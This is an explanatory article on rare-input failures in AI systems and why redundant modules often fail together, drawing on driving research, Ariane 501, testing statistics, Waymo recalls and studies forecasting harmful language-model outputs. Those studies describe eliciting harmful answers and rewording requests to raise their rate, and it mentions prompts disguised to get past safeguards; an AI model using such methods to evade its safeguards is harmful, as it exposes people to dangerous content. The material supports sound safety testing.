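# Corner-case failures in AI systems, and whether redundant modules share them

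## What is a corner-case failure, and what is a redundant module?

A corner-case failure is unsafe behaviour by an AI system that appears only on rare inputs. An input might be a stretch of camera video for a driverless car or a typed request for a language model. Because the inputs that cause the failure are rare, a system can pass extensive testing and still have the flaw. Engineers often guard against such failures with redundant modules, which are two or more modules that do the same task, so that if one fails, another can still do it. How well this works depends on whether the modules fail on different inputs.

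Two collisions in Phoenix on December 11, 2023 are an example of a corner-case failure. A tow truck was improperly pulling a pickup truck backwards, so that the pickup stayed at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo robotaxi hit the pickup, the tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software mispredicted where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Neither robotaxi had a rider, and the collisions caused minor damage and no injuries. Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles autonomously by the time of the recall, so the situation was rare, but both cars that encountered it hit the pickup.

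### What counts as a corner case

A corner case is an input, or a combination of ordinary conditions, that is rare in use and on which a system is unusually likely to fail. Rarity depends on the operational distribution, which is how often each kind of input occurs when the system is in use. Snow, for example, is rare for a taxi fleet in Phoenix but routine for one in Oslo. Failure depends on the particular system, so one car may fail in a scene that another handles correctly. A module's failure rate is the probability that it fails on an input drawn from the operational distribution.

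Most definitions of "corner case" come from research on automated driving, and they don't agree. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) defined it as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the camera image doesn't qualify because, although unpredictable, it has no bearing on the driving. A pedestrian is a relevant object, but one behaving erratically far from the car's path is not in a relevant location. The definition also excludes startling events that the system can predict, because it can act in time.

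This definition is useful because engineers can turn it into a detector. One neural network labels every pixel of the video as road, sky, person and so on. Another predicts the next frame from the previous ones. The detector then looks for large prediction errors on relevant objects near the car's path and gives each frame a score from 0 to 1. The Phoenix pickup fits the definition well because it was a vehicle in the car's path and the software got its motion wrong. A fallen tree doesn't fit, because Bolte and colleagues restricted the relevant objects to things that move by themselves, from people to trains. Sun glare doesn't fit either, because it involves no object. The definition also leaves out failures in which the car predicts a hazard but doesn't respond to it sensibly.

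Another approach is to list the ways a situation can be unusual and sort them into levels. In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) used five levels: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. They ordered these by how hard each should be to detect, from dead pixels, the easiest, to events that unfold over time, the hardest. Their examples are detailed enough to guide anyone recording test data. They also adopted the definition of Bolte and colleagues, though a dead pixel hardly satisfies it.

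Such a list is weak because it reflects what people find unusual rather than what a given system can or cannot do. Breitenstein and colleagues count a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly, but *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) points out that automated driving systems on sale from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) partly addresses this weakness by adding a "method layer" for cases in which a model reaches its own limits, for instance because its training data were incomplete.

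Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ExceptionDrive*, also object that sorting corner cases by object or appearance groups together situations that need different responses from the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. The same stationary vehicle may call for a stop if it blocks the lane, for yielding if it occupies a junction, and for a careful detour if there is space beside it. They defined 21 kinds of hazard or conflict, each with a region to keep out of and a range of acceptable responses. They edited these into images from a pool of 850 real driving scenes, which gave 3,181 test cases, and ran seven planners on them. The planned paths entered the hazard region in 78 to 92 percent of the cases, depending on the planner. These were predicted paths on edited images, so the figures are not crash rates, but they suggest that a system that is "unusually likely to fail" in a given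 situation may fail there most of the time.

Schmidt and colleagues themselves drop the list of situations and start from the training data. In their definition a new observation $x$, with correct label $y$, is a corner case if and only if

$$P_D(x, y) \approx 0,$$

where $P_D$ is the distribution of the data the model saw in training. There are two main ways for this to happen. In a semantic corner case the image as a whole looks ordinary but contains something whose label is missing from the training data, such as an aeroplane on a city street. In a co-variate corner case the contents are familiar and the whole image looks different, as in fog. The older levels map onto these two types roughly as follows.

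| Level in Breitenstein and colleagues | Examples | Type in Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Dead pixels; a camera blinded by low sun | Co-variate |
| Domain | Snow; driving on the left after the Channel Tunnel | Co-variate |
| Object | A bear in a residential street | Semantic |
| Scene | A fallen tree on the road; a street demonstration | Semantic, or no corner case if the model ignores location |
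| Scenario | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer | Covered only in part |

One consequence is that engineers can eliminate a corner case by collecting data. Once a model has trained on fog, fog is no longer a corner case for that model. This improves on the lists because it explains why the same weather can make one system fail but not another.

Taken literally, the definition covers every new photograph, because training data give zero probability to any image that is not in them. In practice, Schmidt and colleagues measure density on the features that a network computes from an image, for example by the distance to nearby training images, so the result depends partly on the network. In their experiment with artificial fog, thick fog was both easier to detect as unusual than light fog and more harmful to accuracy. On a detection score where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect,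 light fog scored 68 and thick fog 99. One network's accuracy at labelling the scene was 76 percent in light fog and 68 percent in thick fog.

A corner case need not cause a failure. The formula does not include failure, and a model may handle a strange input well. The formula also does not include how often an input occurs in use, so a condition missing from the training data would count even if the car met it every day. Schmidt and colleagues also concede that judging single images misses dangers that come from context and time. For example, a driver slows down beside parked cars because a child might run out, although no child is in view. The Phoenix pickup is probably another example, because pickups and tow trucks are familiar objects and the software's error concerned how this pair would move.

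### Rare, novel, adversarial and hard inputs

The term "corner case" tends to cover several different properties. An input is rare if it seldom occurs in use, and novel if nothing like it was in the training data. As an example of a novel but harmless input, Breitenstein and colleagues describe a railway crossing with its gates open, which the software has never encountered but can safely drive across. They contrast this with risky scenarios, which are familiar but still dangerous, such as overtaking a cyclist on a street without a cycle lane.

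Other inputs are hard but common. Low sun blinds a west-facing camera every clear evening, so a system that handles it badly will fail often enough for ordinary testing to reveal the problem. Adversarial inputs are those that someone designs to cause a failure, such as a road sign with carefully placed stickers or a request that disguises its purpose to get past a language model's safeguards. Their frequency depends on attackers, who repeat what works, so an input that would never have arisen by accident can become common within a day. An estimate such as "once in a million" then becomes meaningless.

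Rare inputs do not have to contain anything strange. In a survey of people who test driving systems, which *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* reports, *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) found that 58.9 percent of responses mentioned a lack of diversity in corner cases. One respondent wanted a car at high speed, in heavy fog, at night, that suddenly meets a black animal crossing the road. Each of these is common enough alone. Suppose that five conditions each hold for one minute of driving in twenty, independently of one another. All five then hold together for one minute in 3.2 million, or about once in six years of continuous driving. (Real conditions cluster, fog and darkness for instance, so the true figure for any such combination could be quite different.)

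In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the robotaxi company Zoox describes a real case that required only a few conditions. A Zoox car had to be travelling above 40 miles per hour when another car crept out of a driveway and then stopped. The software could then become wrongly confident that the other car would pull out.

Combinations do not always lower performance, however. Schmidt and colleagues added fog to pictures of small obstacles on the road and tested two networks that detect unfamiliar objects. On a scale up to 100, one network's average precision fell from 55.8 without fog to 50.1 in the thickest fog, while the other's rose slightly, from 66.6 to 69.6.

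The consequences of an error also matter. *Corner cases in machine learning processes* shows a cab carrying an advertisement with a person printed on it, and treats a model's mistaking this person for a real one as a corner case. The error is harmless if the car slows a little, but becomes an unsafe failure if the car brakes hard in fast traffic. For a language model, getting a drug dose wrong is likewise far more dangerous than getting a minor poet's birth year wrong.

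### Failures that recur and failures that come and go

An input-bound failure recurs whenever the system receives the same input, while a random failure occurs on only some runs of a given input. In machinery, random failures come from things like worn parts and loose contacts. Language models have them because they generate text by sampling. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the software draws one of them, so the same request can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next.

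Suppose a company uses a language model to summarise contracts. A random failure occurs if the model copies a payment of 1,500 dollars as 15,000 on one run in fifty and copies it correctly on the rest. Another contract defines "month" on page 90 as 28 days, but the model gives every deadline in calendar months because nearly all the contracts in its training data use the word that way. This failure is input-bound, so running the model again will produce the same wrong deadlines.

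A little arithmetic shows how much the difference matters. Let $q$ be the probability that a single run fails on a given input, and let the company run the model three times and follow the majority. If two failed runs are enough to spoil the vote, the vote fails with probability

$$3q^2 - 2q^3.$$

Asking the same model again remedies only random failures. For the miscopied payment, $q$ is 0.02, and a vote that takes two more runs reduces the failure rate from one in 50 to about one in 845. For the contract with the odd months, $q$ is 1, and the vote fails every time. If a single run fails 60 percent of the time, the majority of three fails 65 percent of the time, so repetition makes the error more likely.

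The collisions in Phoenix look input-bound, because a second car with the same software encountered the same pickup and made the same mistake. A third would presumably have made it too. A redundant module can compensate for this kind of failure only if it differs from the module that failed.

### Redundant arrangements

Redundant modules can be wired together in various ways, and the wiring determines which failures get through.

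In a three-module majority vote, each module does the same task, and a voter outputs the answer that at least two of them share. The system can tolerate one failed module, but if two fail on the same input, they can outvote the correct one. The voter also needs a way to check whether two answers agree, which is easy for temperature readings but harder for steering paths or pages of prose.

If a machine can stop safely, engineers can use two channels, either of which can stop it. A hazard then gets through only if both channels miss it. The pair also causes more false alarms. If each channel stops the machine needlessly once in 1,000 hours, the pair will do so about twice. This arrangement suits a factory press much better than an aircraft in flight. Zoox's cars have a looser version of it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), if a car's tracking loses a person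 beside it after a collision, a separate, parallel system that detects impacts alerts the company's remote staff.

The remaining arrangement is a main module with a checker, which evaluates the main module's output but does not do the task itself. A bad output escapes when the main module produces it and the checker fails to reject it. Bolte and colleagues describe a similar role for their corner-case detector, a "redundant warning function" beside the driving system, but it rates the situation rather than the planned path. Their detector uses a front camera. If the driving system relies on the same camera, glare can blind both.

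### Independence

The case for all of these arrangements usually rests on one multiplication. Take two modules that each fail on one input in 1,000. They are independent if one module's failure on an input tells nothing about whether the other fails on it. In that case the backup still fails on only one in 1,000 of the inputs that defeat the main module, and the two fail together at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

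Two fairly ordinary modules have made a very reliable system. In a majority vote of three such modules, two or more fail together about three times in a million.

The multiplication is valid only if the modules fail independently, and you can't tell whether they do from their separate failure rates. Suppose that the backup fails on half of the inputs that defeat the main module. Each module still fails once in 1,000 when tested alone, but both fail together once in 2,000, which is 500 times as often as the multiplication predicts. Developing the modules separately does not guarantee independence either, since some inputs are hard for everyone. In the extreme case, the modules are two copies of the same software with the same input. The second copy then has every input-bound failure that the first has, so the backup gives no protection against those failures.

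### Ariane flight V88

Ariane flight V88, the first launch of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket, carried such a pair on June 4, 1996. Its two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's orientation and movements in space, ran in parallel with identical hardware and software. The main computer was designed to switch immediately to the backup unit if the active one failed.

The Ariane 5 rocket swerved, broke up and exploded about 37 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single software instruction, which tried to convert a number from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer. The number was above 32,767, the most that such an integer can hold. It came from a routine that aligned the inertial reference unit before lift-off and served no purpose afterwards. On the older Ariane 4, the routine kept running for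 a while so that a launch team could restart an interrupted countdown, and the developers of Ariane 5 had kept it. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, and it grew larger on Ariane 5 because that rocket picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4.

Engineers had looked for variables that might overflow. They identified seven and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor, because they believed physical limits or a wide margin would keep the values small. That was true of the horizontal speed on Ariane 4's path. The large value was out of range for Ariane 4, the rocket the code came from, but it was not a corner case for Ariane 5, because any flight on the planned path would have produced it.

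When the conversion failed, the active unit reported an error and shut down, as its specification required. The main computer could not switch to the backup, because the backup had stopped for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The computer then read the active unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed the Ariane programme's habit of preparing only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit and handing over to an identical one is sensible when the first has broken, but on this flight the plan shut down two units that were not broken.

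## Why do rare inputs escape testing?

One realistic simulation of Ariane 5's planned flight, with the inertial units running, would have exposed the overflow. Corner cases are harder to find because even a large, realistic set of tests may not include them.

### The arithmetic of a clean test record

Suppose that testers draw $n$ inputs at random from the operational distribution, and that the system fails on each with probability $p$. The chance that it passes every test is

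$$(1-p)^n.$$

A system with a high failure rate would be unlikely to pass them all, so a clean record lets the testers rule out high values of $p$. By the usual convention, they rule out any value that would give a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives the cut-off, which for a large number of tests is close to

$$p = \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. To say the same of one in a million, they need three million tests without a failure. If the system fails once along the way, they need about 4.7 million.

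Someone also has to decide whether each output was correct. A person judging one output a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to judge three million.

The same formula shows how a whole class of inputs can go missing. Take a kind of input that occurs once in 100,000, and suppose that the system always fails on it. The chance that 100,000 random tests include no such input is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

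The tests therefore miss the flaw more than one time in three, even if it causes a failure every time the rare input appears. Tripling the number of tests reduces that chance to 5 percent. Likewise, a fleet that drives 10 million miles has a 37 percent chance of never meeting a situation that arises once in 10 million miles.

A single class this rare might not matter much, but there may be many of them. Suppose a system fails on 1,000 kinds of input, each of which occurs once in 100,000 inputs. Together they make up 1 percent of use. About 630 of the kinds will turn up in 100,000 random tests, and engineers can fix those. The tests will miss the other 370, so the repaired system will still fail on about one input in 270.

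### Butler and Finelli's argument

Designers of aircraft controls have often had to keep the probability of failure on a flight of one to ten hours between one in 10 million and one in a billion. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991) argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical amount of testing can establish rates this low. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Even if testers run several copies at once, the expected wait for the first failure is still very long.

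| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A test that ends at the first failure is also unreliable. If the testers accept a 5 percent risk of rejecting a good system, a system ten times worse than required will pass more than half the time. Waiting for three failures makes the test much more reliable but takes 342 years, even with 10,000 copies of the system under test.

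Testing can take decades even if engineers repair each fault as they find it and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli made such a projection from data that Nagel and Skrivan had published in 1982. Over six successive versions, one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 17 repairs, but finding the last bug would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years at 1,000 tests a minute.

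Redundancy seems to reduce the testing needed to show that a system is reliable. Suppose that three versions of a program process the same input each second, the system uses the majority output, and each version fails on one input in a million. Testers can confirm that rate for each version in about five weeks. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same input during an hour is about one in 100 million. Confirming this by testing the whole system would take about 32,000 years, so assuming independence appears to replace nearly all of the testing.

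The difficulty is that independence itself needs evidence. The probability that versions $A$ and $B$ both fail on an input can be written as

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B) + \big[P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)\,P(B)\big].$$

Testing the two versions separately gives the first term. The bracket is zero if the versions are independent. Otherwise, it adds directly to the failure rate without being reduced by multiplication. Without independence, the three-version system's chance of failing in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. To show that the bracket is as small as the system requires, testers have to look for shared failures directly, which takes about as long as testing the whole system.

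A long clean record can mislead. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, two of them would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in 10 million. Testers would have about a 92 percent chance of seeing no shared failures in 100 years. They would be tempted to conclude that the versions are independent, and they would overrate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. Experiments can refute independence when shared failures are common enough to observe, but they cannot establish it at the failure rates that life-critical systems need.

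Butler and Finelli did not rule out a formula that gives the rate of shared failures from quantities testers can measure in a reasonable time. They saw little hope of confirming such a formula, because checking it at very low failure rates would require the same impossible tests.

Butler and Finelli's argument has less force where the target is modest. If two language models each fail on one request in 1,000, a developer can give both of them three million requests and see whether they fail together more than once in a million, provided that software can judge the answers. They also assumed that cost would rarely allow testing more than ten copies at once, but robotaxi companies run thousands of cars. A fleet of 4,500 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, drives nearly 20 million hours a year. A year without a failure would show a rate below about one in 6.6 million hours. That is still far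 from one in a billion, and the fleet would be collecting the evidence on public roads with passengers on board.

### Why better test sets only partly help

Testers can create rare inputs in a simulator, for example by putting a black animal on a foggy road at night as often as they like. These targeted tests find a flaw quickly, but only if somebody has thought of the situation and has not dismissed it, as Ariane's engineers dismissed the overflow. The number of combinations is a further problem, since a list of 50 familiar conditions contains more than two million combinations of five.

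Automated search can find failures that a person's list of test cases would miss, by adjusting an input repeatedly until the system fails. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that it can also find failures so rare that no user will ever encounter them, and miss failures that users will encounter. It may miss these because it searched in the wrong place or stopped too early.

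Targeted tests also don't give an overall failure rate by themselves, because that rate depends on how often the tested condition occurs. Suppose a car fails on one foggy input in ten. In a city where one input in 1,000 is foggy, fog causes a failure on one input in 10,000. The rate rises to one in 200 in a city where one input in 20 is foggy.

Random tests run into the same problem when conditions change, because the rule of three applies only if each kind of input is as common in the tests as in use. Robotaxi companies keep moving into new places. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have kept meeting unexpected situations they have no script for as the company has expanded to 15 US cities. People also find new uses for a language model after its release, and attackers change their requests in response to what the model refuses.

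Software updates also weaken the evidence from testing. As Butler and Finelli point out, each repair produces a new program. If engineers change the software after two million clean tests, they can't run one million more and claim the three million that the rule requires. The old tests still provide some evidence, since a small change usually leaves most behaviour as it was, but engineers have to judge what the change affected to decide how much. That judgement is harder for a neural network, because retraining may alter internal numbers that the network uses for every input.

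### Forecasting failures from near misses

With a language model, testers can learn something even from a test that it passes. Because the software samples the output, the model had some probability of failing on that request, and testers can measure it. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability, and use it to forecast failures that have not yet occurred.

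1. Draw a small set of queries, for example 1,000, from the same distribution as the queries in use.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability $p$. One way is to read off the probability that the model assigns to a particular bad output, and another is to run the query many times and count the bad outputs.
3. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
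4. Keep the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share $S$ of queries that score at least as high. For the highest score among 1,000 queries, the share is one in 1,000, and for the tenth highest it is one in 100.
5. Fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi + b$, to these ten points.
6. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in use. The score there is $-(\log n + b)/a$, and reversing step 3 turns it into a forecast probability for the worst query.

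Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, justifies the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line for high enough scores.

For example, the worst of 1,000 queries might have a one-in-10,000 ($10^{-4}$) chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the tenth worst a one-in-a-million ($10^{-6}$) chance. On a straight line through these two points, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds.

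| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of a dangerous answer from the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

The model would probably have passed all 1,000 tests if testers had run each query once. Testers can also use the line to forecast the chance of at least one bad output over the whole period of use, which can be high even if no single query looks dangerous. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a bad output will produce at least one 63 percent of the time.

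Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all of the queries. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), so some misses were large.

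Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of wording the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran each query at least 100 times on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted answers that contained a telling keyword. The forecasts were more accurate here, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They were right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed one-half.

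The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it does not cover attackers who adapt. It also relies on only ten queries, so the slope of the line can vary by chance with the choice of test set. The largest extrapolations covered about three powers of ten, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require six.

Another limit is that the forecast needs near misses, which some input-bound failures don't have. If one in 100,000 contracts defines a month as 28 days, as in the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing no such contract, and the model's results on ordinary contracts wouldn't reveal the error. Forecasting seems better suited to failures that gradually become more likely, such as when a model refuses a blunt request but is more likely to comply as people word it more cleverly.

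### Measuring small probabilities more cheaply

Measuring a very small elicitation probability by repetition is expensive, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes tens of thousands of runs to measure well. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made this step cheaper. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, and take their samples from that version. They then correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. For $k$ sampled answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the estimate is

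$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Statisticians call the technique importance sampling. It works best when the unsafe version produces the same harmful answers as the original, only more often, so the researchers also searched for the degree of alteration that gave the steadiest estimates. Their results matched those of plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000.

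They also showed how much a single run can miss by giving 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, with its most probable wording, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6 percent with one answer per request, but 64 percent with 10,000, so the ordinary one-answer test could not distinguish the two models.

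Small changes in wording also mattered. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to about one in five. A test set with only one wording of each request can therefore be far from representative of what users type.

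Angell and colleagues complement the work of Jones and colleagues on predicting failures on new queries by supplying direct measurements where Jones and colleagues mostly used fixed sentences. They used 30 percent of the rephrased requests to predict the worst probability among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. This was easier than predicting from 900 queries to 90,000, because the larger group was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one and could contain rewordings of the same requests. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack, and relies on another AI model to decide which answers are harmful.

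### Robotaxi recalls in 2026

Robotaxis have no equivalent forecast in public use, and their rare failures have mostly been discovered on the road. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and the report lists an estimated 100 percent of them as having the defect. Unlike a faulty batch of brake parts, which might affect a few cars in a hundred, a software flaw is present in every car that runs the same software.

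As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This made the cars less likely to encounter deep water but didn't change how they responded to it.

A fleet also meets rare situations quickly. If a situation arises once in 10,000 days of driving, one person who drives every day will meet it about once in 27 years, while a fleet of 4,500 cars will meet it about every two days. Because all the cars respond the same way, failures can come in clusters. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes five Waymo cars that drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on April 19. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software either had not recognised the construction zones or had given too much weight to avoiding other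 hazards. This recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and again an estimated 100 percent had the defect. Waymo began to return to freeways on June 25, and all the recalled vehicles had new software by June 29.

Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes followed the repair between October 1 and November 6. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated the software again on November 6, and that a few days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. California barred Waymo from its freeways from November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the state's reasons included three cars that entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another that tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused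 freeway rides in all its markets. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter counts this as the company's second halt on California freeways that year.

On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, which apparently cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the collision that led to the second recall, in which a car followed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. Each of these events is ordinary, and a test with an officer in plain view would not have revealed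 the flaw. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that such situations are hard for software because people improvise the rules.

A repair may also have failed in the case of school buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had already received new software. In November 2026 the regulator began to investigate whether that update had worked, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

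Waymo says that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats in the report on the November recalls. Nothing in the recalls contradicts this figure, but a crash rate is an average over all driving, so it mostly reflects common situations. The closed-lane incidents that led to a November recall do not affect it, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. If the figure is right, it is a good reason to choose a Waymo over an average driver for an ordinary trip, but it is much weaker evidence about the danger to a road crew working in a closed lane.

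The absence of collisions in those 11 incidents is only weak evidence that they were safe. By the formula for a clean record, the collision risk could be as high as 24 percent per incident. Even that limit assumes the incidents were independent, but three of the cars entered closed lanes on the same day with the same software.

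## Why would independently built modules fail together more often than chance?

Theory predicts that modules will fail together more often than they would by chance, even when separate teams build them from scratch, because some inputs are hard for every team to handle. Such modules should still have different flaws, unlike cars that run the same software.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, uses two emergency cooling pumps of the same type to explain why failures coincide. If one fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely than usual to fail as well. Similarly, a landing in severe wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in calm air, so if one flight-control program fails, the aircraft is probably in a situation that other programmers found hard too.

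### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) formalized this idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the programs that a given development process might produce from the same specification. The difficulty function $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a program produced this way fails on input $x$. An input that every team handles correctly has a difficulty of 0, and one that three teams in ten get wrong has a difficulty of 0.3.

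Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set out the derivation, which takes four steps.

1. Draw an input at random from the operational distribution. A randomly produced module fails on it with probability $\theta(x)$, so the average failure rate of such modules is the average difficulty, $E[\theta]$.
2. Let two teams develop a module each, with no contact between them. On any one input $x$, whether one module fails tells nothing about the other, so both fail with probability $\theta(x) \times \theta(x) = \theta(x)^2$.
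3. Average this over all inputs. The two modules fail together at a rate of $E[\theta^2]$.
4. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The term $(E[\theta])^2$ is the product of the two failure rates, which is the probability that both modules fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if all the inputs that occur in use are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the modules fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

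Eckhardt and Lee used coins to explain why independently built modules fail together more often than chance. Suppose that each of two coins lands tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another, and that someone picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails 25 percent of the time. They actually do so 26 percent of the time, the average of 16 and 36 percent, because both are tossed under the same condition, even though neither coin affects the other.

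### An example with a few hard inputs

The gap is small for the coins because the two conditions are much alike. It can be enormous when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. Suppose that the difficulty is 0.3 on one input in 1,000 and 0.0001 on the rest. The hard inputs are then corner cases, since they are rare and 3,000 times as likely as the others to cause a failure. A module's failure rate is

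$$E[\theta] = 0.001 \times 0.3 + 0.999 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0004,$$

or about one in 2,500. Two independently developed modules fail together at a rate of

$$E[\theta^2] = 0.001 \times 0.3^2 + 0.999 \times 0.0001^2 \approx 0.00009,$$

or about one in 11,000. Independence predicts one in 6 million, so anyone who multiplied the failure rates would overrate the pair by a factor of about 560.

| | Hard inputs | Other inputs |
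|---|---|---|
| Share of all inputs | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of one module's failures | 75% | 25% |
| Share of failures by both modules | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Factor by which a second module reduces failures | 3.3 | 10,000 |

Only 0.1 percent of inputs are hard, but 75 percent of the inputs that one module fails on are hard. The other module therefore fails on about 22 percent of those inputs, compared with 0.04 percent of all inputs.

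Redundancy still helps, because the pair fails less than a quarter as often as one module. But it helps least on corner cases, which are usually the reason for adding a second module. Adding more modules doesn't change this much. Three modules all fail together about once in 37,000 inputs, compared with once in 16 billion if their failures were independent. If the three take a majority vote, the vote fails about once in 4,600 inputs, which is more than half as often as a single module.

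Improving the modules may not reduce shared failures either, if the improvement misses the hard inputs. Random testing mostly exposes failures on common inputs. Suppose it lets developers remove every failure outside the hard inputs. Each module's failure rate then falls by a quarter, to one in 3,300, but the pair still fails together once in 11,000 inputs. If the developers instead make every input ten times less difficult, the shared failure rate falls by a factor of 100, but it is still about 560 times the rate that independence predicts for the improved modules.

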